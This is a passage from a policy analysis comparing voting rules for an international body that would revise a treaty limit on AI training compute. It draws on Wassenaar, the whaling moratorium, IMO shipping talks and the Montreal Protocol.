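The American dates come mainly from Bureau of Industry and Security notices, including *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012), *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017) and *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The bureau also published the 2013 increase, and International Trade Compliance Update gives the date of the 2017 increase.

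Consensus caused only part of this delay. In the United States, the president had to report to Congress 60 days before raising the limit. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, he reported the December 2009 raise on 7 February 2011, so the new limit could not apply before April. A compute body could avoid such delays if its decisions took effect without new national rules, though legislatures might refuse to ratify a treaty on those terms.

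Between 2005 and 2021 the limit rose about 93-fold, or 33% a year. If computing performance doubles every two years, the usual rule of thumb for chips, it grows 256-fold over the same period, 2.7 times as much as the limit did. The limit kept up between 2011 and 2017, when members raised it almost tenfold, but lagged before and after. The lists show no change since 2021, and the EU's amendments of November 2025, which incorporate the Wassenaar list of December 2024, do not change it.

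This record is respectable for export controls, but a compute limit would need quicker revisions. The 2005 proposal took eight months to be agreed, and American rules typically followed about nine months later. With algorithmic progress at threefold a year, a 17-month delay gives a delay factor of 4.7. A four-year gap between revisions, such as the one after 2017, gives a factor of 81.

Wassenaar's members also faced the opposite pressure from the one that members of an AI body would face. As hardware improves, a fixed export limit becomes stricter, because more and more ordinary machines exceed it. Manufacturers lose sales and lobby for a higher limit, and the *Summary of Changes* of February 2017 explains the latest raise as a response to "market evolution". A fixed compute limit becomes looser over time, which suits AI developers, so they would have good reason to lobby against a cut.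 Every change in the table is a raise, so Wassenaar's record is little evidence of whether members would agree by consensus to lower a limit repeatedly.

They did agree to tighten the lists in other ways. In 2013 they added software for breaking into computers, and in December 2021 they added design software for an advanced type of transistor. Russia invaded Ukraine two months later.

### Wassenaar since 2022

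After the invasion, the United States, the EU and other supporters of Ukraine restricted trade with Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted in its 2022 survey that they based their lists of banned goods partly on the Wassenaar lists, which Russia had helped to write. Russia therefore had a good reason to keep new technologies off the Wassenaar lists. According to Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026), it used the consensus rule to block new controls on emerging technologies. This also delayed EU controls, because European law gives the Commission little scope to add controls that the international groups have not agreed.

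The other members cannot easily remove Russia, because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure that would work without Russia's consent. According to an analysis summarised by WorldECR (2024), a trade publication, Russia would neither vote for its own removal nor leave. Russia also uses consensus to keep other countries out. In a document reported in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), the Montenegrin government complains that Russia is obstructing new members, although Montenegro has met all the conditions.

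Members have responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. The Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom introduced national controls, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the European Commission proposed expanding the EU's common list to include technologies that Russia had blocked. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists the resulting new entries for quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, and computers containing certain integrated circuits. The EU's legal argument was that its member states had already committed, as members of Wassenaar, to control these items.

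This workaround took time. The EU made its additions more than three and a half years after the invasion. Over that period, an AI compute limit would have loosened by a factor of about 47 at the threefold annual rate. National controls came sooner but covered fewer exporters.

The arrangement still works for less contentious items. At the December 2025 plenary, members updated entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They scheduled their next plenary for December 2026. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* also describes small updates to the lists in 2025, and says Russia vetoed several additions. Nobody seriously tried to dismantle the system, which SIPRI takes as a sign that many states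 still value it.

A compute body could copy the workaround only in some cases. Export controls restrict a government's own companies, so a group of willing governments can stop most sales of a product without the objector's cooperation if their companies make most of it. Likewise, if a small state blocked a cut in the compute limit, the United States and China could apply the lower limit at home and lose very little. But if one of them objected, the others could restrain only themselves, and the developer they worried about most could keep training under the old limit.

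### Whether large states get their way anyway

Some scholars doubt that consensus gives small states as much power as it seems to. *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (Steinberg, 2002) distinguishes two kinds of bargaining in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), which both decided by consensus. When governments bargain within the rules, a deal has to leave every member at least as well off as before, and the gains are roughly even. When they use power from outside the rules, they are "invisibly weighting" the process, and the deal can favour the strong and leave some members worse off. For example, a government with a large market might threaten to close it to an objector, or to make a separate agreement that leaves the objector out.

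According to Steinberg, governments launched trade rounds through the first kind of bargaining and closed them through the second. The closing stage matters more because it produces the binding law. The United States and the European Community also dominated the drafting of proposals. He thinks the powerful states kept the consensus rule partly because it helped them learn what others would accept, and they used this information to set the agenda. He calls this organised hypocrisy because states are formally equal but the outcomes reflect their power.

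Small states could still block a change, because pressure has to work on every objector, and the WTO has had about 150 members for much of its history. *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) accepts that members differ in their ability to maintain a veto, but also finds that consensus favours the status quo and makes change extremely difficult. It recommends that members keep seeking consensus while a vote remains possible, so that an objector who expects to lose the vote has a reason to settle.

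Russia's conduct in Wassenaar supports the reply, at least for members with little left to lose. The United States and the EU had far larger markets, but they had already imposed heavy sanctions, so threatening more was less effective. Steinberg's argument works better for a country that depends on the large states. In a compute body, a small state that imports all its chips would be easy to pressure, and the United States and China together could probably overcome most small states' objections. Neither could pressure the other that way without a wider confrontation.

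### The test case and the decision to join

In the test case, every line-up includes at least one opponent of the cut. If the opponents object, the cut fails each time.

| Line-up | Objectors | Result | Compute share of members who wanted the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States | fails | 26% |
| B | China | fails | 84% |
| C | Ten developing states other than China | fails | about 97% |
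| D | The United States and five other developed states | fails | 19% to 23% |

The last column shows how much computing capacity a voluntary cut outside the body could cover. In line-up C, the United States and China could agree to cut their own limits, and the ten objectors would together hold only about 3% of the world's capacity. In line-up B, the supporters hold 84%, but most of that is American, and an American government would probably not accept a lower limit that China had just refused. A voluntary cut would achieve least in A and D.

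The leading states could also keep pressing the ten objectors in line-up C to give way. If each had an 80% chance of giving way, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would do so is only about 11%. In practice the chance is probably higher, since each state that gives way leaves the rest more exposed to pressure. In line-up A only one government has to change its mind, but no other member has much leverage over it.

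Consensus removes the loss a government would suffer from being outvoted, which is *c* in the joining condition. This makes it the safest rule for the United States and for China. Each is as protected as it would be with a formal veto but doesn't have to defend a special privilege, and neither has to worry about which side the other members will take.

The drawback is that eighteen other governments get the same protection. In the earlier example, where only the United States and China could block revisions, 64% passed. If each of the other eighteen members independently let 98% of revisions through, only about 44% would pass. Some of those members might object for reasons unrelated to AI, such as to win access to chips or relief from sanctions. The body might be unable to expel a member that kept doing this, as Wassenaar's members have found.

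A leading state that wants the limit lowered as algorithms improve should therefore prefer a narrower rule that lets only it and its rival block changes. One that thinks the limit is too strict may well prefer consensus, because another government can often take the blame when a proposed cut fails.

China has a further reason to find consensus attractive. According to the analysis WorldECR summarised, Russia values its seat in Wassenaar partly because it can keep the arrangement from being directed against it. China is outside Wassenaar and has long been a target of export controls, so it could reasonably want the same assurance from a compute body. Other governments would then be giving China the power to block changes, as Russia has done in Wassenaar since 2022. Because they might be unable to lower the starting limit later, negotiating it would be much harder.

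## Qualified majority: most states can bind the rest

Under a qualified majority, a single objector cannot stop a revision. Each member has one vote, and a proposal usually needs two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes. A draft AI treaty from September 2025 would have a council decide by majority vote. Two existing bodies already vote on numerical limits this way: the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. In both, a large majority voted for strict limits, and a few determined states then escaped or stalled them.

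### What counts as two-thirds

In a body of twenty members, two-thirds of the membership is 14 votes and three-quarters is 15. Seven members can therefore block a proposal under the first rule, and six under the second. Many treaties instead count only members "present and voting", and normally leave out those that abstain. A proposal then passes if

*F* / (*F* + *A*) ≥ *q*

where *F* is the number of votes in favour, *A* the number against and *q* the required share. Two real votes show how much this matters. The first, in 1982, was on whaling. The second was on ship emissions, and its figures come from Gabbatiss (2025), in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*.

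| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Share in favour, leaving out abstentions | Share in favour, counting abstentions | Share required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling, July 1982 | 25 | 7 | 5 | 78% | 68% | 75% |
| Ship emissions, April 2025 | 63 | 16 | 25 | 80% | 61% | two-thirds, at the later adoption vote |

The whaling vote would have failed if abstentions had counted. The shipping vote was only a preliminary approval, but the same support would have been enough for adoption under only one of the two counting methods.

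A quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, also affects the result. Suppose the 20-member body has a quorum of 11 and counts only members present and voting. If 11 members attend and three abstain, six of the eight votes cast can change a limit that applies to all 20 members. Requiring 14 votes from the whole membership prevents this, but every absence then has the same effect as a vote against.

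Governments under pressure often abstain, because abstaining offends both sides less than a vote would. In line-up D of the test case, exactly 14 members support the cut, so it fails under the 14-vote rule if one of them abstains. If the rule counts only members present and voting, two supporters can abstain and the cut still passes, by 12 votes to 6. A powerful opponent should therefore prefer the rule that counts the whole membership, since it then only has to persuade friendly governments to abstain.

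### Why majority voting works in the European Union

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, has a more elaborate rule. Under Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union, a law proposed by the European Commission needs the support of 55% of the states (15 of the 27), and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority needs at least four states with more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the population, but they cannot block a law without a fourth state. An abstention counts as a vote against.

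If a compute treaty required at least four states to block a revision, the United States and China could not block one even together. Neither seems likely to sign such a treaty.

EU governments mostly comply when outvoted, for reasons that would largely not apply in a compute body. They vote on so many subjects that each government can expect to win sometimes. The EU's Court of Justice can fine a state that disobeys, and the Commission can withhold money the state would receive from the common budget. In 2024 the court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day, for failing to carry out an earlier judgment on asylum. Hungary did not pay, so the Commission began deducting the money from Hungary's EU funds. No international body pays the United States or China enough for such a deduction to matter.

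Even the EU requires unanimity on taxation and most foreign policy, and majority voting has gone badly on at least one subject close to sovereignty. In September 2015 the Council voted to distribute 120,000 asylum seekers among the member states, against the votes of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary took none. The court dismissed Hungary and Slovakia's challenge to the scheme in September 2017, but it did not find Hungary in breach for refusing to take part until April 2020, more than two years after the scheme had expired. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, a compute limit would loosen by a factor of about 150 between the vote and the 2020 judgment.

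### The whaling moratorium

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (1946) gives each member of the whaling commission one vote and requires three-quarters of the votes cast to change a catch limit. A change takes effect 90 days after the commission notifies governments of it. Any government can exempt itself by objecting within that time. An objection also postpones the change for everyone by another 90 days so that other governments can decide whether to object too.

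In 1972 a UN conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, but the proposal could not win the required three-quarters majority in the International Whaling Commission. Over the next decade many countries without a whaling industry joined the commission. In July 1982 it voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union, Iceland, Brazil, Peru and South Korea voted against.

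Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union and Peru then lodged objections. Japan and the Soviet Union had the biggest whaling fleets, so the objections at first exempted much of the industry that the moratorium's supporters most wanted to stop.

The United States, rather than the convention, put pressure on objecting countries. American law provided for reducing a country's fishing rights in American waters if it undermined the commission's decisions. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Japan agreed to withdraw its own and ended its commercial whaling by 1988. Norway kept its objection and legally resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

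Japan also went on catching whales under an exemption for scientific research, until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. A state that had lost a vote on the compute limit could use the exemptions in Scher and colleagues' draft in a similar way.

Lifting the moratorium would also take three-quarters of the votes. In September 2018, Japan proposed a return to commercial whaling. The proposal needed 51 of the 68 votes and lost by 41 to 27. In December, Japan announced that it would leave. Its membership ended on 30 June 2019, and its ships began commercial whaling in Japanese waters the next day. The departure did limited damage because Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic at the same time.

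A qualified majority can therefore lock in a strict limit as well as a loose one. If a compute body cut its limit too far, seven of its twenty members could stop the others from raising it again. That would worry a government that already thinks compute limits are a mistake. Algorithmic progress would, however, relax the limit in effect over time, which doesn't happen with a catch limit of zero.

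Voting by state also gives countries a reason to recruit allies as members. Opponents of whaling reached a three-quarters majority partly through new members, and supporters of whaling later recruited some too. By 2006 the supporters had enough votes to pass a declaration, 33 to 32, that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but not the three-quarters needed to end it. A compute body would need admission rules. Otherwise, the two leading AI states might compete to bring in friendly governments that have hardly any chips.

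### The vote on ship emissions

In 2023 the IMO's members unanimously agreed that international shipping should reach net-zero emissions by around 2050. The Net-Zero Framework would enforce this by limiting the emissions intensity of ships' fuel. According to Gabbatiss, the easier of its two targets would require a 4% reduction in 2028, rising to 30% in 2035, and the harder one would rise from 17% to 43% over the same period. Shipowners who missed the targets would pay up to $380 for each tonne of excess emissions. Most of the money would go into a fund for cleaner shipping and for poorer countries.

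The framework was already a compromise. Before the April 2025 meeting, more than 60 countries had supported a simple levy on all ship emissions. They probably had enough votes to win, according to a Swiss Commodity Trading Association analysis that Gabbatiss cites. They gave up the levy to get wider agreement, and the IMO's secretary-general had indicated that he did not want to force a vote. Saudi Arabia, which opposed the compromise, finally called for a vote and lost by 63 to 16.

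The EU, China, India and Brazil voted in favour. Pacific island states were among the 25 that abstained, because they wanted a stronger measure. The United States had withdrawn its delegation midweek.

This vote only sent the text forward for adoption in October, when it would need a two-thirds majority, according to SWZ Maritime's *IMO postpones decision on shipping's Net-Zero Framework* (2025). If adopted, the text would take effect unless enough shipping states objected.

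The American government spent the months in between trying to change the result. In April it had sent IMO members' London embassies a statement threatening "reciprocal measures", Lloyd's List reported. In August four cabinet members described the framework as a carbon tax imposed by "an unaccountable UN organization" and said they would "not hesitate to retaliate" (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025, *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*). The State Department later told Lloyd's List that it was preparing tariffs, visa restrictions and port levies.

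Some of the threats were personal. Nine diplomats described them in an account published by The San Juan Daily Star. American officials told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors would no longer be allowed ashore in American ports, and told Caribbean diplomats that they might be barred from the United States. E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* cites eight European envoys, officials and campaigners, who confirmed that delegates had reported similar warnings. These sources are anonymous, but their accounts are consistent with the threats the US government made openly.

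On 17 October 2025 Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year, which needed only a simple majority. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49 (Marine Link, *UN Shipping Agency Votes to Postpone Carbon Price Decision for a Year*, 2025), and 21 members abstained (Argus, *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing*, 2025). China, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, which had also supported the framework, abstained.

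If members had divided the same way on adoption, the framework would have won 46% of the votes, far short of two-thirds. This is only a rough guide, because some of those who voted for delay might have supported adoption. The diplomats who spoke about the threats thought the threats had effectively killed the deal. But threats probably do not explain every changed vote. China is hard to intimidate with visas and port charges, and Cyprus gave its own reason. According to Politis' *EU Rift at IMO as Cyprus and Greece Abstain*, the Cypriot government thought adoption by a very thin margin could make the rules harder to implement and encourage countries to write regional ones.

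### What happened in 2026

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the framework survived the spring meeting unchanged, but members agreed to accept new amendments to it. Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and other opponents argued that any measure should require consensus. This suited them much better than the IMO's actual rules because they had already lost one vote on the substance.

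The supporters may still have had enough votes. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that, after a working group in September, observers thought at least two-thirds of states favoured a central system of charges and rewards. This was an impression from closed meetings, and it is easier for a state to agree with an approach in a working group than to vote for it after an American threat.

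The estimate was not tested because no vote took place that week. The IMO had provisionally reserved 4 December for the adoption vote, but when the regular committee opened on 30 November, it extended its meeting to cover that day. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) explains that a working group had just ended without an agreed text. Several delegations had also begun to argue that the pollution treaty gave the IMO no power to require payments.

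The committee ended by approving a weaker text as the basis for further talks. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the text replaces the two sets of targets with a single set that splits in two at an unspecified date, and it leaves the numbers open. Under it, companies that missed their targets could invest in clean shipping projects, and perhaps profit from them, instead of paying into the fund. Members would have to approve a new text in April 2027 and could adopt it that October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. Tuvalu has threatened to go to the International Court of Justice.

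Ships would now have to comply from 2030 at the earliest, instead of 2028. The same two-year delay to a compute limit would give a delay factor of 9 at the threefold rate. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that countries may weaken the framework in pursuit of consensus. This warning seems fair, since the majority has made most of the concessions so far, even though the rules never required it to win over the United States.

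The IMO is slow even when its members agree. At their April 2025 meeting they adopted a technical change to the rules on ship engines that takes effect on 1 March 2027, according to the IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session* (2025). In those nearly 23 months, a compute limit could loosen by a factor of about 8. A compute body could choose shorter periods. If it met every month and used the whaling commission's 90-day period, a change could take effect about four months after the need for it arose, provided that the proposal was ready and nobody objected. The limit would loosen by a factor of 1.4 in that time.

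### Whose side the United States is on

In both cases, American pressure affected what happened after the vote more than the voting rule did. The United States opposed whaling, and its threats helped turn a moratorium with large exemptions into one that most whaling countries obeyed. It lost the first vote on ship emissions, but its threats helped undo the result.

The United States managed this even though, as Gabbatiss notes, it is not among the biggest players in shipping. Other countries could have charged ships in their own ports without American agreement, but they gave way. In AI, the United States has most of the leading developers and designs most of the chips, so small states would find it harder to resist. They would also gain less by resisting, since a limit that did not apply to American companies would leave out much of the training that worries them.

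The comparison is imperfect because the American government attacked the framework as a tax, and a compute limit need not raise any money. A different administration might also bargain more gently, or support the limit. But the complaint about an unaccountable UN organisation would apply equally to a body that voted on AI training, and President Trump has made much the same complaint about international regulation of AI.

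### What an opt-out would do

An opt-out makes a qualified majority much easier to accept, because a government that can exempt itself from any decision loses little by being outvoted (*c* in the joining condition falls close to zero). Without the right to object, some whaling countries would probably have left in 1982 or never joined. Members that object also stay in the organisation, where others can inspect them and press them to change their minds, as happened with Peru and Japan.

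Opt-outs would severely weaken a compute limit, because the states most likely to object are the ones whose training matters most. If the United States opted out in line-up A, the cut would apply to members with 26% of computing capacity. Those members could have made a voluntary cut after consensus failed, so the vote would add little beyond a legal obligation on states that already agreed.

One state's objection can also lead others to object. If China opts out in line-up B, the United States might well refuse to accept a lower limit than China's, even though it voted for the cut. The whaling convention's second 90 days would give the United States time to object too, and the cut would then apply to only 10% of capacity. An opt-out reduces *b* as well as *c*, since each leading state must expect the other to use it.

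An objecting state would presumably remain under the old limit. It could use three times as much computation as the other members after one objection, and 27 times as much after objecting to three yearly cuts in a row. Drafters could contain this by making each objection expire after, say, six months unless the government renewed it publicly. A determined government could easily keep renewing its objection, but a new government could accept the limit by letting the objection expire.

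The rules could also deny the opt-out to any state with more than a certain share of the world's computing capacity. The limit would then cover the training that matters, but the clause would not protect the two governments with the most to lose, whose consent it was meant to win. Opt-outs for small states would do less harm to the limit, but they are also less necessary, since access to chips may be reason enough for those states to join.

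### The test case and the decision to join

With 14 of 20 votes needed, the cut passes in three of the four line-ups.

| Line-up | Votes for | Result with 14 needed | Result with 15 needed | Compute share covered if every opponent opts out (14 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: United States opposed | 19 | passes | passes | 26% |
| B: China opposed | 19 | passes | passes | 84% |
| C: ten developing states opposed | 10 | fails | fails | no cut |
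| D: United States and five other developed states opposed | 14 | passes | fails | 19% to 23% |

Under this rule, the cut does not pass in line-up C, where it would be easiest to enforce because both leading AI states want it. In line-up A the cut passes easily, but the vote does nothing to make the United States obey it.

These results assume that votes stay fixed, which the shipping case makes doubtful. To defeat the cut, the United States has to turn one supporter in line-up D and six of the 19 in line-up A. Between April and October 2025 the framework's side shrank from 63 votes to 49, a drop of a little over a fifth, although the two votes were on different questions. The same proportional loss would leave about 15 supporters in line-up A, one more than the cut needs to pass. With its control over chips, the United States could quite possibly turn more supporters than that.

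A government deciding whether to join would also consider which members would likely vote with it. Seven members can block a revision. China would need six of the eleven other developing states. The United States would need six of the seven other developed states, so it could lose only one. Neither could rely on its group, since developing states vote against China's wishes in line-ups B and C, and many of America's allies supported the shipping framework in April 2025.

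The fifteen small states together have 15 votes and 4% of computing capacity. If they all agreed, they could change the limit against the wishes of the United States, China and the three medium-sized states. They are unlikely to all agree, but American opponents of the treaty would mention the possibility when the Senate considered ratification.

The United States would therefore have a high *c* unless it had an opt-out, and its government already rejects much weaker forms of international control. China might find the rule more tolerable because it has more potential allies, but it could still end up alone, as in line-up B. Raising the threshold would not remove this risk for either state unless all 20 votes were required, because the cut has 19 votes in both A and B.

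## Double majorities: the Montreal Protocol and other bodies that count groups separately

Under a qualified majority, one group of states can impose a limit on another even when most of that other group opposes it. In line-up D of the test case, 14 of 20 votes are enough to pass the cut although six of the eight developed states vote against it. A double majority prevents this by requiring a proposal to win a majority in each group. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has such a rule. The protocol is probably the best precedent for a compute limit because its members have repeatedly lowered numerical limits, which Wassenaar's members have never done for computers.

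### How the Montreal Protocol revises a limit

The protocol limits how much of each listed substance a country may produce and consume. The original list contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Article 5 gives developing countries that use little of these substances ten extra years to comply. Negotiators call these countries Article 5 parties, and China is one.

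Article 2(9) sets out how the parties change a limit. Under the current text, reproduced in *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), they must base any change on a scientific, technical and economic assessment. They carry out an assessment at least every four years and convene the expert panels at least a year before each one. The secretariat must circulate a proposed change at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

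At the meeting, the parties must make "every effort" to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote as a last resort. The proposal passes if

*F* ≥ 2*A*, *F*₅ > *A*₅ and *F*ₙ > *A*ₙ

where *F* is the number of votes in favour and *A* the number against. The subscript 5 marks the votes of Article 5 parties and *n* those of all the others. A proposal therefore needs two-thirds of the votes overall and more than half of the votes in each group. Abstentions don't count.

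The United Nations then notifies every government. The new limit takes effect six months later, unless the decision sets a different date, and it binds all parties, including those that voted against it. A party can opt out only by leaving the protocol, which requires a year's notice, so even one that gave notice immediately would have to obey the new limit for about six months.

DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, finds it astonishing that scholars have written so little about this procedure. International bodies usually let states opt out of a new rule, as the whaling commission does, or wait for each state to ratify it, but the Montreal procedure does neither.

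The protocol calls these changes adjustments. They can only alter the limits on substances already listed. Adding a substance or changing the procedure itself requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties often adopted adjustments and amendments at the same meeting, so the dates in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003) allow a direct comparison.

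| Meeting | Adjustments in force | Months after meeting | Amendment in force (ratifying states only) | Months after meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 | August 1992 | 25 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | 10 | June 1994 | 19 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | August 1996 | 8 | none adopted | – |
| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 | 9 | November 1999 | 26 |
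| Beijing, December 1999 | July 2000 | 8 | February 2002 | 27 |

The parties adopted two more rounds of adjustments, in Montreal in September 2007 and in Quito in November 2018. In the four cases that can be compared, the adjustments took effect between 9 and 19 months before the amendment. They also applied to more countries. By September 1999 the protocol had 170 parties, according to DeSombre, but only 136 had ratified the London Amendment and 99 the Copenhagen Amendment.

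The adjustments ranged from tiny to drastic. In 1995 the parties tightened the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which industry was using as interim substitutes for CFCs, by replacing the words "three point one" with "two point eight", as *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. The 1987 treaty required developed countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by 1999, but after the adjustments of 1990 and 1992 they had to stop by 1996. The treaty only froze their consumption of halons, but they later had to end it by 1994.

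A compute treaty could make the same distinction. The body could change the FLOP limit by adjustment, while a new unit of measurement or new inspection powers would need an amendment. Governments would then know in advance how far the other members could bind them. But the unit might become outdated, as Wassenaar's did, and the body would have to wait years for ratifications before everyone used the new one.

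It is unclear whether the parties have ever voted on an adjustment. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997), the official notice of that year's round, cites only Article 2(9), which covers both consensus and voting. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists the meetings but not how they adopted the adjustments. If the parties always reached consensus, the possibility of a vote may still have made objectors more willing to settle, but the protocol would then provide no evidence about how a great power behaves after losing a vote.

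### How fast a compute body could copy it

The six months' notice and the six months before a decision takes effect add up to a year, even if everyone agrees. In practice the second stage took 8 to 10 months, because the six months start only when the United Nations sends out the notification. A change therefore took at least 14 to 16 months from proposal to effect, plus any wait for the expert assessment. At the threefold annual rate, a compute limit would loosen by a factor of about 3.6 to 4.3 in those 14 to 16 months. If efficiency grew sixtyfold a year, the limit would loosen by a factor of 60 in the first year.

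The ozone negotiators could move more slowly because a limit on tonnes of CFCs doesn't become less strict if nobody revises it. They also scheduled cuts several years in advance, so one decision covered several cuts.

A double majority doesn't require any of these delays. A compute body could keep a permanent expert panel and allow 30 days for notice and 30 days for entry into force. A proposal would then take about two months, and the limit would loosen by a factor of 1.2 in that time. But governments would have much less time to consult their ministries and companies, and a government that doubts the treaty may insist on the longer periods precisely because they are long.

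### The bargain in London

Under the original 1987 rule, a change needed two-thirds of the votes, and the parties in favour had to account for at least half of total consumption of the controlled substances. Industrial countries used most of these substances, so no change could pass unless some of them voted for it, however many developing countries did. Developing countries could also block a change, but only if they had more than a third of the votes.

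The 1987 treaty also required more support to stop its scheduled 50% cut in CFCs than to deepen it. The cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Advocates of compute limits might like a similar rule for raising a limit, but a government that already thinks the limit is too strict would be unlikely to agree to one.

Developing countries still used few CFCs in 1987, and protecting the ozone layer ranked low among their concerns. They had bargaining power because cuts elsewhere would achieve much less if their people bought refrigerators and air conditioners that ran on CFCs. The other parties therefore needed them to join, but extra time to comply had not, on its own, persuaded enough of them.

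The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* sets out the package that the parties agreed in London in June 1990. They replaced the consumption test with separate majorities for Article 5 parties and for the rest. In the same amendment they created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying with the limits. Developed countries finance the fund according to the United Nations scale of contributions. Both groups sit on its executive committee in balanced numbers. If the parties cannot agree on its budget, they decide by the same double majority, so neither group can raise or cut it alone.

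The amendment also recognises that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the finance and technology they receive. A developing country that considers this help inadequate can declare that it is unable to meet a limit. The other parties cannot then start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the matter at their next meeting. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the fund was meant to encourage developing countries to sign.

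DeSombre notes that the London change made it easier for the parties to act without the consent of some important members. The biggest users of CFCs became easier to outvote because their consumption no longer counted in the vote, but they accepted this in return for wider membership. A similar trade looks harder for AI. Rich countries needed India to use fewer CFCs in future, but a compute treaty needs little from most developing countries beyond a promise not to host large data centres for companies trying to avoid the limit.

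The new voting rule took effect only in August 1992 because it was part of an amendment. The parties therefore adopted the 1990 adjustments, including the full phase-out of CFCs, while the old rule was still in force. The old wording continued to apply to states that had not ratified the amendment. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints the two versions side by side and lists 65 ratifications by July 1993. In a close vote, members could have disagreed about which version applied. A compute body would be more likely to face this kind of dispute because it would vote more often and on more contested questions, so its founders would do well to settle the rule before the treaty takes effect.

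### Whether the rule explains the success

DeSombre shows that industry did not already have cheap substitutes during the ozone negotiations, although people often assume that such substitutes made the negotiations easy. DuPont, a major CFC producer, had stopped looking for most substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed its research only in 1986. That year, an industry association said that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future. In 1988, the year after the protocol, DuPont and AT&T announced competitively priced substitutes for uses such as electronics and food packaging.

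Many other substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Companies developed them anyway because the treaty guaranteed that a large number of customers would have to buy them. Taxes on ozone-depleting substances then narrowed the price gap. The American tax began in 1990 at $1.37 a pound, multiplied by a measure of how much each substance damaged the ozone layer, and the base rate reached $5.35 in 1995. By the middle of the decade, many of the taxed substances cost three times what they would have cost without the tax.

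Trade restrictions gave countries another reason to join. From 1990 the parties had to ban imports of the original substances from countries outside the protocol, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to those countries. A country without its own CFC factories therefore had little to gain from staying out. Under the London Amendment, a state that rejects the limits on a substance counts as an outsider for that substance.

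The voting rule probably contributed least of these. Most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, phased out the substances earlier than the protocol required, which suggests that the rule was not forcing them. The adjustment procedure did let governments act faster once they were willing. If they had used amendments, their decisions in London would have taken 17 months longer to come into force and would have bound only those that ratified. Compliance was also imperfect. Industry estimates from the 1990s suggest that up to 20% of the CFCs in use may have come from the black market.

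In AI, industry's incentives would partly work against the limit. Limits on CFCs rewarded companies for inventing substitutes that spared the ozone layer, whereas a compute limit rewards developers for finding algorithms that get more capability from the same computation, which makes the limit less effective. A deep cut could therefore speed up the algorithmic progress that makes the next cut necessary. This seems a serious weakness in the analogy, unless the treaty also restricts research into algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose.

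Trade restrictions carry over better, though they would put pressure on countries that import their chips and hardly any on the United States.

### Coffee exporters and importers

In the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, governments tried to stabilise coffee prices by limiting how much each exporting country could sell. A council set the total quota every year. Exporting and importing countries voted as separate groups, each group holding 1,000 votes in total, and most of the important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes in both groups. The *Accord international de 1983 sur le Café* (1983), a later version of the treaty, calls this a "distributed two-thirds majority".

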